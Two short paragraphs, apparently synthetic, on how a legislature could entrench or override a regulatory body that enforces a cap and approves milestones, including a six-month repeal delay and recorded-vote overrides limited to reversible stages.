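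In a country where an ordinary majority can repeal any statute, parliament could repeal the law that created the body, including any clause meant to make abolition difficult. Putting the body in the constitution would protect it better, but its design would surely have some mistakes at first, and these would then be hard to correct. A reasonable start would be an ordinary statute under which repeal took effect only after six months, with the existing cap in force until then. A determined parliament could remove the delay too, but it would have to do so openly.

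If parliament could override individual refusals, a government that disagreed with one decision would have less reason to abolish the whole body. But under pressure from foreign competition, parliament might use the power at every milestone, which would make the body advisory in practice. The override would be safest for stages that the country could later reverse, with a recorded vote and published reasons. For irreversible steps, parliament should have to change the law itself, preferably after an election in which voters could say whether they wanted the change.
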